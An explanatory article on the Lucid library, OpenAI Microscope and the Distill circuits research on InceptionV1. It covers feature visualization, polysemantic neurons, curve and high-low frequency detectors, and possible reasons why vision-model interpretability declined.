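# Lucid, OpenAI Microscope and the Stalling of Vision-Model Interpretability

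## Neurons, features and circuits in image classifiers

Lucid and OpenAI's Microscope are tools for studying the inside of image classifiers, the neural networks that assign a photograph to a category such as "Siberian husky". Lucid is a software library for making pictures of what the parts of a classifier respond to. Microscope is a public website of such pictures, covering every significant layer and neuron of eight vision models. Between 2018 and 2021, a small group at Google and OpenAI built both and used them to reverse-engineer one classifier, InceptionV1, in the circuits thread, a series of nine articles in the online journal Distill.

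The work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a trained network's behaviour by working out what its internal parts compute. Lucid's owner later archived its code repository, making it read-only, and Distill stopped publishing. Most mechanistic interpretability research is now on language models.

### From pixels to class scores

A classifier takes in an image as a grid of numbers. For InceptionV1, the grid is 224 pixels wide and 224 high, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue. The network performs layers of arithmetic on these numbers and outputs 1,000 scores, one for each category in the ImageNet competition, a standard test of image recognition. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues described InceptionV1's full design in *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (2014), where they named it GoogLeNet.

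The basic operation is the convolution. A filter, a small grid of weights, covers one patch of the image. The network multiplies each value in the patch by the matching weight, adds up the products and replaces a negative total with zero. The result is high where the patch resembles the pattern in the weights, for instance an upright edge with dark on the left and light on the right. The network repeats this calculation with the same weights across the whole image. The results form a new grid of numbers, called a channel, which shows where the pattern occurs and how strongly.

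InceptionV1's first layer has 64 filters, each seven pixels square, which move across the image in steps of two pixels and turn it into 64 channels of 112 by 112 numbers. Later layers apply the same operation to channels instead of colours, so a filter can combine edges into a corner or a curve. Most of the network consists of nine "Inception modules", each of which runs filters of several sizes side by side and stacks the resulting channels. Pooling layers in between shrink the grid by keeping only the largest value in each neighbourhood. By the last module, the grid has shrunk to seven by seven and the number of channels has grown to 1,024. The network averages each channel over its 49 positions, and a final layer computes the 1,000 scores as weighted sums of those averages. Training adjusts the network's weights until the scores fit the labels on the training images.

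The Distill articles use "neuron" to mean a whole channel, because every position in a channel applies the same detector. Neuron 4e:55, for example, is channel 55 of module 4e.

Counted this way, InceptionV1 has around 10,000 neurons according to Distill, which described the number as "still on a scale that a group effort could attack". The output channels in the plan by Szegedy and colleagues add up to about 5,800, so the 10,000 figure presumably includes intermediate channels. The first five layers have only 1,056 neurons, few enough for one person to look at every one.

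The proposal was to study the network neuron by neuron. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a talk by the group's lead author, Olah (2020) divided the job into working out what all the neurons detect and then working out the weights that connect them. The first step is necessary because a weight can't be interpreted without knowing what the neurons it connects detect. He reported that, by the group's own estimate, it understood about 3,000 neurons "quite well", with about 80 per cent coverage in the early layers. The project's chat channel had more than 300 members at the time, but only about 20 took an active part, and about ten were researchers working on circuits projects. Dividing 10,000 neurons among ten people would give each a thousand, which is laborious but not unreasonable.

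The group relied heavily on two kinds of picture to find out what a neuron detects. Dataset examples are the real images that activate the neuron most strongly. Feature visualizations are images optimized to activate it strongly. The two help resolve different uncertainties. Olah gave the example of neuron 4b:409, whose dataset examples show dog heads. The photographs alone don't show whether the neuron responds to the head, the snout or a kind of fur found only on heads. The optimized image contains a snout, eyes and fur in roughly their proper arrangement, which suggests that the neuron responds to the head.

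### Features, circuits and three claims

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents. For example, InceptionV1 has a family of neurons that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each neuron responds to curves at its own angle, and a curve at one of those angles is a feature. Features need not match neurons one to one. A feature may correspond to a direction, which is a weighted mix of several neurons in a layer, much as north-east is a mix of north and east.

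A circuit is a set of features and the weights between them that carry out an identifiable computation. For example, one neuron in the middle of InceptionV1 responds to cars. It has positive weights from window detectors in the upper part of the area it covers and from wheel detectors in the lower part. The window, wheel and car detectors form a circuit with the weights between them.

Whether such things really exist in a network, and repay close study, was a matter of dispute when Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, opened the circuits thread in March 2020. They made three claims:

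- Features are the fundamental units of neural networks. They correspond to directions, and researchers can study and understand them rigorously.
- Weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can also study and understand rigorously.
- Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. The essay's name for this is universality.

The essay calls all three claims speculative and compares them with Theodor Schwann's three claims about cells from 1839, two of which survive in modern biology and one of which turned out to be badly wrong. When the essay appeared, sceptics argued that classifiers respond mainly to texture, or that researchers were misreading neurons that seemed to have a meaning. Olah and colleagues responded with evidence from thousands of hours spent examining individual neurons and from detailed tests on a few of them.

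They had much less evidence for universality. They had seen curve detectors and a few other simple features in several convolutional networks besides InceptionV1, and in networks trained on a different set of photographs. They called this evidence anecdotal. Six years later, in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) find support for a weak form of the claim, that separately trained models arrive at similar computations. They find less support for the strong form, that the models' internal representations also converge.

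If features recur across models, a catalogue made from one old classifier remains useful when newer models replace it. Olah and colleagues acknowledged that if features do not recur, researchers would have to pick a handful of important models and hope that these stop changing every year.

### Neurons with more than one meaning

Some neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Neuron 4e:55 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Its feature visualizations show whiskers, fur and shiny bodywork, with no sign of a subtle property that all three share. Polysemantic neurons make circuits hard to read, because a single weight between two neurons with five meanings each stands for 25 possible connections.

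Superposition is the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons by letting the features overlap. For example, the InceptionV1 layer after the car neuron described above has no neuron as specific to cars, and the car feature is spread over several neurons that mainly respond to dogs. Later layers can still tell cars and dogs apart as long as the two seldom appear in the same picture.

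In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) deliberately produced superposition in tiny networks trained on artificial data. They gave a network five features to store in two dimensions. When the features were often present together, the network represented the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was rare, it stored all five as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so a reading of one feature picks up about 31 per cent of its neighbour's strength. This interference does little harm if the neighbour is usually absent. The experiment proves that superposition can happen in a very simple setting. Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis for large language models, and they cite work in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for each feature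 to have its own.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. If *x* is the list of neuron activations at one position in an image, the autoencoder approximates it as

*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁(*x*)*d*₁ + *f*₂(*x*)*d*₂ + …

Here each *d* is the direction of one feature, each *f*(*x*) is how strongly that feature is present, and *b* is a constant. Training penalizes both the approximation error and the total strength of the features. The second penalty pushes most *f* values to zero for any given image.

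Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied sparse autoencoders to the network that the circuits thread had studied. One polysemantic neuron in that network responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into two features for single curves and one for the double curve, and the double-curve feature weakened as Gorton raised the penalty on feature strength. Gorton describes the paper as a very early report and gives examples but no systematic count. The circuits thread did not use sparse autoencoders. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), which used them to separate a language model's features from superposition, appeared two years after the thread's last articles.

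The models changed too. Seven months after *Zoom In*, *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and processes them with attention, as language models process tokens (words or pieces of words). Attention lets each patch draw on information from every other patch. At InceptionV1's resolution, a photograph becomes a sequence of 196 patches, each 16 pixels square. In a photograph of a dog, the patch containing the snout can draw on the one containing the tail in the first layer, whereas a first-layer filter in InceptionV1 covers only seven by seven pixels.

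### The question of cause

Researchers often credit released tools with steering what a field studies. In *Prisma*, a paper describing a newer toolkit for vision models, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) say that good tools and public model weights helped drive progress on language models. In vision, the tools lapsed and research declined, so one might conclude that the loss of tools caused the decline.

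The lack of a maintained library could be a cause of the researchers' departure or a result of it. Without one, a newcomer has to rebuild the basics before the first experiment and may well choose another subject. But maintainers have little reason to repair a library with few users, so the researchers may have left first. The two could also share a cause, since people would have had reason to give up both the method and its software if the study of single neurons had stopped producing answers.

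Dates help only partly with this, because a researcher can change subject long before their last paper on the old one appears, and software can stop working long before its owner archives it. The scope also matters. Work on the neurons of InceptionV1 is only a small part of the effort to explain the internals of vision models, so a decline in that work need not mean a decline in the whole field.

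There are four accounts to weigh:

- Missing tools held vision research back, as Joseph and colleagues argue when they write that it "lagged behind partially" for want of tools, pretrained weights and standard code.
- Researchers moved to language models first, and the tools lapsed after them because too few people remained to use and repair them.
- The methods had reached their limits, chiefly because of polysemantic neurons, which Gorton calls a roadblock for circuit analysis based on neurons.
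- Vision interpretability did not stall but moved on to other models and methods, several of which *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) lists while describing the mechanistic study of vision transformers as "still emerging".

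## How Lucid and OpenAI Microscope worked

Both tools depend on feature visualization, which makes an image that strongly activates a chosen neuron. Lucid runs this procedure on the network and neuron the user picks, while Microscope stores images that OpenAI had already made with Lucid. The basic technique dates from 2009 but produced poor images for years. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert explained why in *Feature Visualization* (2017) and described the combination of remedies that Lucid uses.

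### Climbing the gradient

Training keeps the images fixed and adjusts the weights. Feature visualization keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image:

1. Choose an objective, which is a number computed from the network's activations that the image should make as large as possible.
2. Start from an image of random noise.
3. Calculate the gradient, which gives for every pixel how fast the objective would rise if that pixel's value rose. Change all the pixels slightly in that direction.
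4. Repeat the third step a set number of times and keep the last image.

In a two-pixel example, a neuron has weights 3 and 4, so its activation is 3*x*₁ + 4*x*₂. The input's length is fixed at 1, because otherwise the activation could grow without limit. Gradient ascent starts at (1, 0), where the activation is 3. The gradient is (3, 4), so a step of 0.1 times the gradient leads to (1.3, 0.4). Dividing by the length of 1.36 gives about (0.96, 0.29), with an activation of 4.04. Three more steps give activations of 4.56, 4.80 and 4.91. The input approaches (0.6, 0.8), where the activation reaches its maximum of 5. The pixels end up in the same proportion as the weights, so the finished image shows what the neuron responds to.

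Many layers lie between the pixels and a neuron in the middle of InceptionV1, so the gradient of the neuron's activation changes whenever the image changes, and the program has to recalculate it at every step. The optimization may also end at a local maximum, so two runs that start from different noise can produce different pictures.

The objective determines what the picture represents. In the table, *h*[*x*, *y*, *z*] is the activation of neuron *z* at position (*x*, *y*) in the image.

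| Objective | Quantity to maximize | What the image brings out |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron at one position | *h*[*x*, *y*, *z*] | The neuron's preferred pattern, once |
| Whole neuron | *h*[*x*, *y*, *z*] added up over all positions | The same pattern across the image |
| Direction | *h*[*x*, *y*] · *v*, for a chosen mix of neurons *v* | What the mix responds to |
| Whole layer | The squares of all activations in the layer, added up | Anything that the layer responds to strongly |
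| Class score | The score for a category such as "Labrador retriever" | Evidence for the category |
| Class probability | The score after conversion to a probability | Evidence for the category and against the others |

Most pictures in *Feature Visualization* use the whole-neuron objective. DeepDream, a program Google released in 2015 that became popular for its psychedelic images, uses the whole-layer objective.

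Optimizing an image to raise a class's score gave better pictures than optimizing it to raise the class's probability. A network turns its scores into probabilities by comparing them, so an image can raise one class's probability just by lowering the scores of the others. If there are only two classes and both score 2, each has a probability of 50 per cent. If the second score falls to −1, the first class's probability rises to 95 per cent, although the image contains no more evidence for it. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert call this the standard explanation and offer another, that converting scores to probabilities makes the image harder to optimize.

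### Why the plain version gives noise

When the program adjusts the pixels directly, it produces an image full of fine, meaningless patterns that the neuron still responds to strongly. After enough steps, some of what the neuron detects in photographs also appears, but the fine patterns dominate. These patterns seem closely related to adversarial examples, which are images with small, deliberate changes that make a classifier give a wrong answer.

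Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert did not fully understand why the patterns form, but they thought an important part of the cause was pooling layers and layers whose filters move across the image more than one pixel at a time. In InceptionV1's first layer, the seven-pixel filters move two pixels at a time, so the pixels along a row fall alternately under four filter positions and three. Counting both dimensions, a pixel away from the border affects 16, 12 or nine positions. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the contributions from all of them, so it tends to be larger at some pixels than at their neighbours, in a checkerboard unrelated to the chosen neuron. Pooling layers make this worse because they pass the gradient back only to the largest value in each neighbourhood. The checkerboard builds up in the picture over hundreds of optimization steps.

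The image can be noisy even when the optimization succeeds. Lucid's tutorial prints the objective's value after 512 steps. For neuron 4a:476, the value is about 2,420 without the random transformations described below and about 1,196 with a broad set of them. These are single runs, but the difference is large. Because an image with fewer restrictions activates the neuron more strongly, a longer or more careful optimization would not by itself produce a readable picture.

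### Shifts, rotations and scalings

Lucid's first remedy is to shift the image slightly before every step. A fine pattern that depends on exact alignment with the filters loses its effect when the image moves by a pixel or two, but an eye or a wheel still activates the neuron. Over many steps, the patterns that still work after a shift build up, and the others largely cancel out.

For most of the pictures in *Feature Visualization*, the program took 2,560 steps. At each step, it padded the image by 16 pixels, shifted it by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5 per cent and rotated it by up to five degrees. It then shifted the image again by up to eight pixels and cropped the padding. It chose the exact shifts, scaling and rotation at random each time.

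### Waves and colours instead of pixels

The second remedy changes how the program describes the image. If the gradient for two neighbouring pixels is (5, −3), a step of size 0.1 changes them by +0.5 and −0.3, making one lighter and the other darker. The program can instead describe the pair by a shared brightness *s* and a contrast *d*, so that the pixels are *s* + 0.1*d* and *s* − 0.1*d*. The gradient is then 5 − 3 = 2 for *s* and 0.1 × (5 + 3) = 0.8 for *d*. A step of size 0.1 now raises *s* by 0.2 and *d* by 0.08, so both pixels get lighter by nearly the same amount, 0.208 and 0.192. Every pair of pixel values is still possible, and the objective is the same, but contrast between neighbours builds up only if the gradient keeps pointing towards it over many steps.

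A Fourier parameterization describes the whole image as a sum of waves, from broad ones that span the picture to fine ones that alternate from pixel to pixel, and the program adjusts the strength of each wave. In photographs, the broad waves are much stronger than the fine ones. Lucid scales the waves to match, so an adjustment of a given size changes the broad structure of the image more than the fine detail.

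Colours need similar treatment because the red, green and blue values in photographs tend to rise and fall together. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert measured how strongly they do so in the training images, which gave a three-by-three matrix *C*. Cholesky decomposition, a standard technique, factors this matrix into *C* = *LL*ᵀ. The program adjusts three independent numbers *u* for each pixel and calculates *Lu* to get the colour. A step in any direction therefore changes the colours in combinations common in photographs.

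Lucid's tutorial compares the two descriptions on neuron 4a:2. After 512 steps, the objective reaches about 809 with plain pixels and 1,191 with waves and decorrelated colours. Unlike the random transformations, the remedy raises the activation here, which suggests that it mainly makes the optimisation more efficient. It may also lead to different pictures, but the 2017 article leaves this open. Optimisation on plain pixels was still improving after very long runs, so it might eventually have reached the same result, but the new description also seemed to reduce the fine patterns when all other remedies were off.

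Some earlier researchers penalized differences between neighbouring pixels or blurred the image at each step, which suppresses noise but also genuine edges. Others searched only among images that a second, generative network could produce. This gives the most photorealistic results, but a viewer can't tell which details come from the classifier and which from the generator. Lucid's pictures look stranger, but apart from the general statistics of photographs, everything in them is there because it raised the objective.

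### Lucid's parts

Google released Lucid on 6 March 2018. Olah and Satyanarayan (2018) announced it in a post on Google's research blog as a library that built on the DeepDream code. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert wrote most of it. Its main design decision was to separate the choices described above, so that a researcher could change one and leave the others alone:

- The model zoo supplies trained networks ready for use. From version 0.3, Lucid gave access to 27 vision models through the same commands.
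- Objectives specify what to maximize. A user can add, subtract and scale them like numbers, for instance to find an image that activates two neurons at once.
- Parameterizations specify how to describe the image, as pixels or as waves, with or without decorrelated colours.
- Transformations are the random shifts, rotations and scalings.
- The renderer puts these parts together, runs the climb and displays the image.
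- Notebooks are web pages that combine explanations with code. They run in the browser on Google's Colab service, which offered free use of a graphics processor, so a newcomer needed neither special hardware nor an installation.

Rendering one neuron takes a few lines of code:

```python
import lucid.modelzoo.vision_models as models
from lucid.optvis import render

network = models.InceptionV1()
network.load_graphdef()
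render.render_vis(network, "mixed4a_pre_relu:476")
```

The first two lines load the relevant parts of the library, and the next two load InceptionV1 with its trained weights. The last line makes the picture. Its quoted text refers to neuron 476 of module 4a, and "pre_relu" means that Lucid uses the activation before the network replaces negative values with zero. Otherwise, the gradient would be zero wherever the neuron was inactive, as it may well be in the starting noise. Lucid applies its standard parameterization and transformations because the user hasn't specified any others.

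Lucid's README described it as research code with no guarantee, maintained by volunteers who could offer little technical support. The library ran only on version 1 of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning framework.

### Three articles that used the library

Three Distill articles published before the circuits thread show what researchers wanted from Lucid. Each addressed a shortcoming of visualizing a single neuron with a single image.

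One picture may show only one of the things a neuron responds to, so *Feature Visualization* generated several at once and added a term to the objective that rewarded differences between them. Neuron 4a:143 shows the benefit most clearly. Its ordinary picture contains eyes and downward curves, so a viewer might conclude that it detects the tops of dogs' heads. Some of the varied pictures have no eyes, and one has upward curves, which suggests that the neuron responds to fur texture instead. The dataset examples broadly supported this, and included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. However, rewarding differences can also add features, such as eyes, that have nothing to do with the neuron.

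The article also examined mixtures of neurons. Adding a neuron that responds to black-and-white images to one that responds to mosaics produced a black-and-white mosaic. Random mixtures also often produced interpretable pictures, though less often than single neurons. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert wrote that they had "almost no clue" which mixtures researchers should study. They reported this difficulty with using neurons as units of analysis in 2017, before Google announced Lucid.

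The next article connected the pictures to the network's decisions. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018), in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, began with a photograph and listed the neurons that it activated, each with its feature visualization in place of a number. A reader then sees a picture of a floppy ear rather than "neuron 538". To estimate how much a neuron contributed to a category, the authors used

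contribution ≈ *h* × ∂*s*/∂*h*

where *h* is the neuron's activation and *s* is the category's score. If a floppy-ear neuron has an activation of 2, and each extra unit raises the "Labrador retriever" score by 0.5, the estimated contribution is 1. The estimate treats the rest of the network as a straight line. This is exact for the last module, whose activations feed into the scores as weighted sums, and only approximate for earlier ones.

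A single photograph produces far too many activations to inspect. Module 4d alone outputs 528 channels of 14 by 14 numbers, or more than 100,000 values. The article arranged these in a table with 196 rows for the positions and 528 columns for the neurons. It then used non-negative matrix factorization, a standard method for summarizing tables, to approximate the table with a small number of groups. Each group consists of a mix of neurons and a map of where in the image that mix is active. The groups apply only to that photograph and have to be recalculated for a new one.

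Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues cautioned that other researchers had found many methods of estimating contributions unreliable, and that some neurons were polysemantic. They also said they used InceptionV1 because its neurons seemed "unusually semantically meaningful", and that they did not yet know why. Results from a network chosen for its readable neurons are weak evidence about how readable other networks are.

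In the third article, *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) tried to give an overview of a whole layer. They ran a million training photographs through InceptionV1 and recorded the activations of all the neurons in a layer at one random position in each photograph. To place similar sets of activations near one another, they used UMAP, a program that arranges complex data in two dimensions. They then divided this map into a grid, averaged the activations in each cell and made a feature visualization of every average. On the finished map for module 4c, animal heads lie in one corner, followed in order by fur, legs, bare ground, beaches and open water.

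These pictures needed a modified objective, which multiplies the dot product of the activations and the target direction by the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose that the target is the direction *v* = (0.6, 0.8). The activations (10, 0) have a dot product of 6 with *v*, while the activations (3, 4) have a dot product of only 5, although they point in exactly the same direction as *v*. Multiplying by the cosine lowers the first score to 6 × 0.6 = 3.6 and leaves the second at 5, so the image with the correct mix of neurons scores higher.

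The atlas also led to testable predictions. Comparing the activations that favour "grey whale" with those that favour "great white shark" revealed one cell that resembled both a shark's mouth and the red stitching on a baseball. When the researchers pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, the classifier's answer changed to "great white shark". They then tried ten such patches on 1,000 images each, with patches of random noise as a control. The answer changed to the intended category in about two in five images, and in about one in two when they chose the best corner and size for the patch. Computer-optimized patches work far more reliably, but the result still matters because people devised these patches by looking at the atlas's pictures and measured how often they worked.

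The atlas took several minutes to several hours to make, and its layout depended heavily on the settings. It could not show how features combine. Atlases of two slightly different models were also hard to compare, so they were of little use to someone trying to improve a model.

### What Microscope contained

Lucid let anyone make feature visualizations, but each person had to generate their own. OpenAI launched Microscope in April 2020 so that researchers could look them up instead. OpenAI made all of the site's visualizations with Lucid, which it was helping to maintain by then.

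A visitor chose a model and saw a diagram of its layers. Each layer opened a page of neurons, often hundreds of them, and each neuron had its own page with a permanent link. InfoQ's *Open AI Microscope* (2020) lists three kinds of material: feature visualizations, dataset examples, and plots of the neuron's responses to families of synthetic images. Unlike a handful of photographs, such a plot can show how the response changes with a property, because a synthetic family varies that property in a controlled way.

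The models included InceptionV1 and AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012. They also included a version of ResNet, a later and deeper design, and a second AlexNet trained on Places, a collection of scene photographs.

OpenAI's post refers to eight models in its opening sentence but later says that the initial release includes nine. InfoQ and Synced's *OpenAI Puts CV Models Under Their Microscope* (2020) give eight, while VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches Microscope to visualize the neurons in popular machine learning models* gives nine. The Next Web (2020) says that the site had images for eight systems, then quotes OpenAI's sentence about nine. Eight is therefore the more likely number at launch, but OpenAI's post doesn't explain the difference.

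There were three practical arguments for Microscope, and the first was speed. Lucid takes minutes to render a neuron, and Microscope cut the wait to seconds. OpenAI said this speed had been essential in helping its own researchers find unexpected features.

A link also let other people check a claim, because it identifies exactly one neuron in one model. This mattered because at least five versions of InceptionV1 were in circulation, and neuron 447 in one might not match neuron 447 in another.

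The third benefit was saved computing time. Visualizing a network systematically can take hundreds of hours on a graphics processor. At two minutes per neuron, for example, InceptionV1's roughly 5,800 output channels would take about 190 hours. OpenAI did this work once and encouraged others to reuse the images, so a student without a budget could start with the same images as a laboratory.

In a passage on the site quoted by Analytics India Magazine, OpenAI described Microscope's main value as "providing persistent, shared artefacts" for long-term comparisons of the models. It also hoped that neuroscientists and others from neighbouring fields would use the site. A website of finished images suits long-term comparison well because the images remain usable even if the software that made them stops working, but adding a new model requires working software and someone to run it. OpenAI said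 at launch that it planned to add models and techniques "in the coming months".

### Checking a claim about a car detector

OpenAI's post gives an example of the kind of claim Microscope was meant to help with. A researcher proposes that neuron 4c:447 detects cars, and that the network builds it from a wheel detector (4b:373) and a window detector (4b:237).

A reader would start with the page for 4c:447. If the claim is right, the feature visualization should contain recognizable car parts, and most of the dataset examples should be photographs of cars. The reader would then open the other two pages and look for wheels and windows. Photographs of clocks and dinner plates on the page for 4b:373 would count against the claim, because they would suggest that the unit detects round objects in general. The check takes a minute or two and requires no code.

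However, the dataset examples cover only strong activations. A neuron whose top photographs all show wheels may also respond weakly to many other things, and those responses still affect the next layer. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had recommended looking at the whole range of activations for this reason.

The pictures also can't establish that the car neuron is built from the other two. Module 4b outputs 512 channels, and the car neuron could in principle draw on any of them. To test this, the reader needs the weights, which should show the car circuit's arrangement of windows above wheels. A separate tool, the Weight Explorer, displayed the weights between each InceptionV1 neuron and those in the layers before and after it. *200 COP in MI*, a guide to open problems in mechanistic interpretability, calls the Weight Explorer "somewhat janky" but recommends it alongside Microscope. A reader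 who could program could also load the network and read the weights directly.

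## What the Distill circuits thread found

The circuits thread consists of nine articles published between March 2020 and April 2021. While looking up a neuron in Microscope takes a few seconds, the same group examined a few families of neurons far more closely in the thread and, in one case, spent months on ten of them. Their strongest result concerns neurons that detect curves, because they worked out how the network computes the curves and then rebuilt the computation by hand.

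### An open thread of short papers

A single circuit is a small subject for a machine-learning paper, so Distill created the thread, a format that collects short articles on one circuit or one family of neurons. Distill described these articles as "early stage exploratory research". Anyone could join the project's public Slack channel, ask for a small project or suggest an article. The thread's previous authors chose which articles to include, and an uninvolved editor settled disagreements. Distill also invited experts from neighbouring fields to add critical comments. It planned to try two threads and then reconsider the format.

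After *Zoom In* set out the thread's three claims, the second article sorted all the neurons in InceptionV1's first five layers into families. About a quarter of the third layer's neurons detect lines, for example, while the fifth layer already contains detectors for object boundaries and very small heads. The researchers sorted the neurons by hand, using feature visualizations, dataset examples and weights, which caught some errors that an automatic method would make. For instance, one neuron in module 3b correlates best with cats but appears to detect whiskers that point left. However, the researchers spent only a few minutes on many of the neurons, and they considered many of the families categories of convenience.

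### Ten neurons that detect curves

Most researchers accepted that image classifiers contain edge detectors, but many doubted that they contain detectors for ears or faces. Curves lie between the two, and they are easy to draw for experiments. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, therefore studied ten neurons in module 3b and defended four claims about them:

- Curves themselves activate the neurons, not something that merely tends to accompany curves.
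- The neurons respond to curves of many sizes, colours and textures.
- They have no second, unrelated meaning.
- Together, they cover curves at every angle.

Feature visualization provides the most direct evidence that curves cause the ten neurons to fire. Optimizing an image to activate any of them produces a curve, and the procedure adds only what raises the activation. The researchers still got only curves when they rewarded differences between the images, which should reveal any other feature that activates a neuron as strongly.

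An optimized image shows only the extreme of a neuron's behaviour, so Cammarata and colleagues also examined the full range of responses to real photographs. They focused on neuron 3b:379, which activates in about 11 per cent of cases. The photographs with the highest values contain curves like the one in the optimized image. Those with lower positive values contain curves that are too flat or slightly off-angle, and those with values near zero mostly contain straight lines. Photographs with the most negative values, which the network then replaces with zero, contain curves more than 45 degrees away from the preferred angle.

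Many of the top photographs show clocks, so the neuron could be a clock detector. To rule this out, the researchers multiplied the activation of each neuron in the previous module by its weight to 3b:379, which gives that neuron's contribution. They then made a feature visualization of all the contributions for each photograph. The visualizations showed that the curves in the photographs caused the activation.

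Cammarata also labelled more than 800 photographs by hand, without seeing the activations, as curves, imperfect curves, curves at an opposing angle or unrelated images. The labels corresponded well to different levels of activation, but strong activations are rare, and most of the images labelled as curves fall in the range where the neuron responds weakly or not at all.

The researchers therefore weighted each case by the size of the activation. If a neuron has an activation of 10 in each of 100 cases and 500 in each of four others, the four make up less than 4 per cent of the cases but two-thirds of the total activation. On this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55 per cent of the activity of 3b:379. The researchers attributed the rest to noisy images and labelling errors. Cammarata had begun to see afterimages after looking at hundreds of curves, and the pictures of contributions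 revealed faint curves that he had missed. This explanation is plausible, but they did not report how much of the rest it covers. The 55 per cent figure is the weakest part of the argument that the neuron has only one meaning.

Drawn images allowed more precise tests. Simple drawings of curves raised the neurons' activations to as much as 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs, and colour made little difference. The researchers also drew angles made of two straight lines. A neuron responded when one line ran along its preferred curve, and most strongly when both did. Its response increased as they rounded off the corner, which suggests that it prefers curves to other shapes in the same orientation. The drawings also exposed a weakness, since barely visible changes in angle or curvature could shift the activation by several standard deviations.

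To test the family as a whole, the researchers rotated photographs that activated one neuron and recorded the responses of the others. The resulting tuning curves show one neuron's response fading as its neighbour's rises around the circle, except for two large gaps at the top. Neurons that respond to two different curve angles help fill these gaps, and later work with sparse autoencoders found more curve features there.

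Neuron 4a:406, in the next module, appears to detect upward curves but also responds, puzzlingly, at two other angles. Its dataset examples show the rims of cups and pans seen at a slant, so Cammarata and colleagues preferred to call it a tilted-circle detector. They gave it as an example of how subjective interpretation can be.

### Rebuilding the curve detectors by hand

These experiments compare images with activations and leave the computation in between unexamined. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, read that computation from the weights. The circuit has about 50,000 parameters and works in four steps:

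1. The first layer detects short edges.
2. The next neurons combine the edges into rough beginnings of lines.
3. Later neurons build lines and small curves from these.
4. The ten neurons in module 3b combine the lines and small curves into larger curves.

The last step is the easiest to see in the weights. Each small-curve detector connects to each large-curve detector through a five-by-five grid of weights. The weights along the line of the large curve are positive if the two detectors respond most strongly to similar angles, and negative if they respond most strongly to opposite angles. The large-curve detector therefore responds more strongly when small pieces of the right curve are present along that line.

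In a simplified example, the curve passes through five positions. The weight at each position is 1 for small curves at the matching angle and −1 for small curves at the opposite angle. A complete matching curve gives a total of 5, and a piece that covers only three positions gives 3. The complete curve turned upside down gives −5, which the network replaces with zero.

The researchers did not have to interpret all 50,000 numbers separately, because the ten detectors use roughly the same pattern of weights, rotated to different angles, and many of the earlier neurons repeat in the same way. Understanding one copy largely explains the others, which reduces the amount to explain about fiftyfold, to the equivalent of some 1,000 numbers.

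Researchers who expect to find a curve detector may read one into the weights. To test their understanding, Olah wrote the weights of a new network by hand, without copying them from InceptionV1. Cammarata developed it further for *Curve Circuits*, which compares the two networks on drawn curves. The handwritten neurons respond approximately as the originals do across a range of sizes and angles, but they are less robust to changes in colour and texture.

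The comparison on drawn curves measures the neurons' responses, not how many photographs the whole network classifies correctly, and it gives no percentage for recovered performance. It therefore supports a narrower claim than a common summary of this work, which is that the researchers put the handwritten neurons back into InceptionV1 and mostly recovered its original performance. How much handwritten curve detectors can recover, especially if they also handle colour, remained an open problem.

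Even so, this is the best evidence in the thread that people can understand part of a trained network. A wrong account of the algorithm would probably not have produced working curve detectors. The test shows that the algorithm is enough to detect curves, but not that it describes everything the original neurons do. Olah and colleagues had already noted many smaller weights whose role they did not understand. Their grids also leave out a step inside the module that replaces negative intermediate values with zero.

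### Neurons that respond to a change in detail

In *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, Schubert, Voss and colleagues (2021) described a family of neurons that they had not expected, unlike curve detectors, which researchers might have predicted. Fifteen neurons in module 3a respond to fine detail on one side and smooth or coarse patterns on the other. The dataset examples include a microphone's metal mesh and a hummingbird's head feathers against blurred backgrounds. Such a contrast often marks the edge of an object in focus, but the neurons also respond to watermark text, where there is no object boundary.

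The group found the family while systematically examining InceptionV1's early layers. It is the thread's clearest example of the unexpected features that OpenAI credited partly to Microscope's fast browsing. Voss and colleagues (2021) give Microscope more specific credit in *Branch Specialization*, the article on how neurons group together in separate parts of a layer. They state that they discovered this grouping only because an early version of Microscope made it easy to browse a layer's neurons. This claim comes from the tool's builders, though they also made the discovery themselves.

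Schubert and colleagues tested the detectors with drawn patterns, varying the angle and the difference in detail between the two sides. Each neuron preferred a limited range of angles, and the family covered all 360 degrees. The weights explain these preferences. All the detectors draw on the same two groups of neurons in the previous layer, one for fine textures and one for coarse textures. Each detector has positive weights from one group on one side and from the other group on the opposite side. Rotating this arrangement gives the other members of the family.

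To check that the two groups were real, the researchers used non-negative matrix factorization to summarize the weights as two mixtures of neurons. In tests on drawn textures, one mixture responded to fine patterns and the other to coarse ones, largely regardless of angle.

The next module, 3b, uses the family's output mainly to find object boundaries. Of the 20 neurons in 3b with the strongest connections to the family, eight help detect boundaries. These eight mostly ignore which side has the finer detail, as a boundary detector should.

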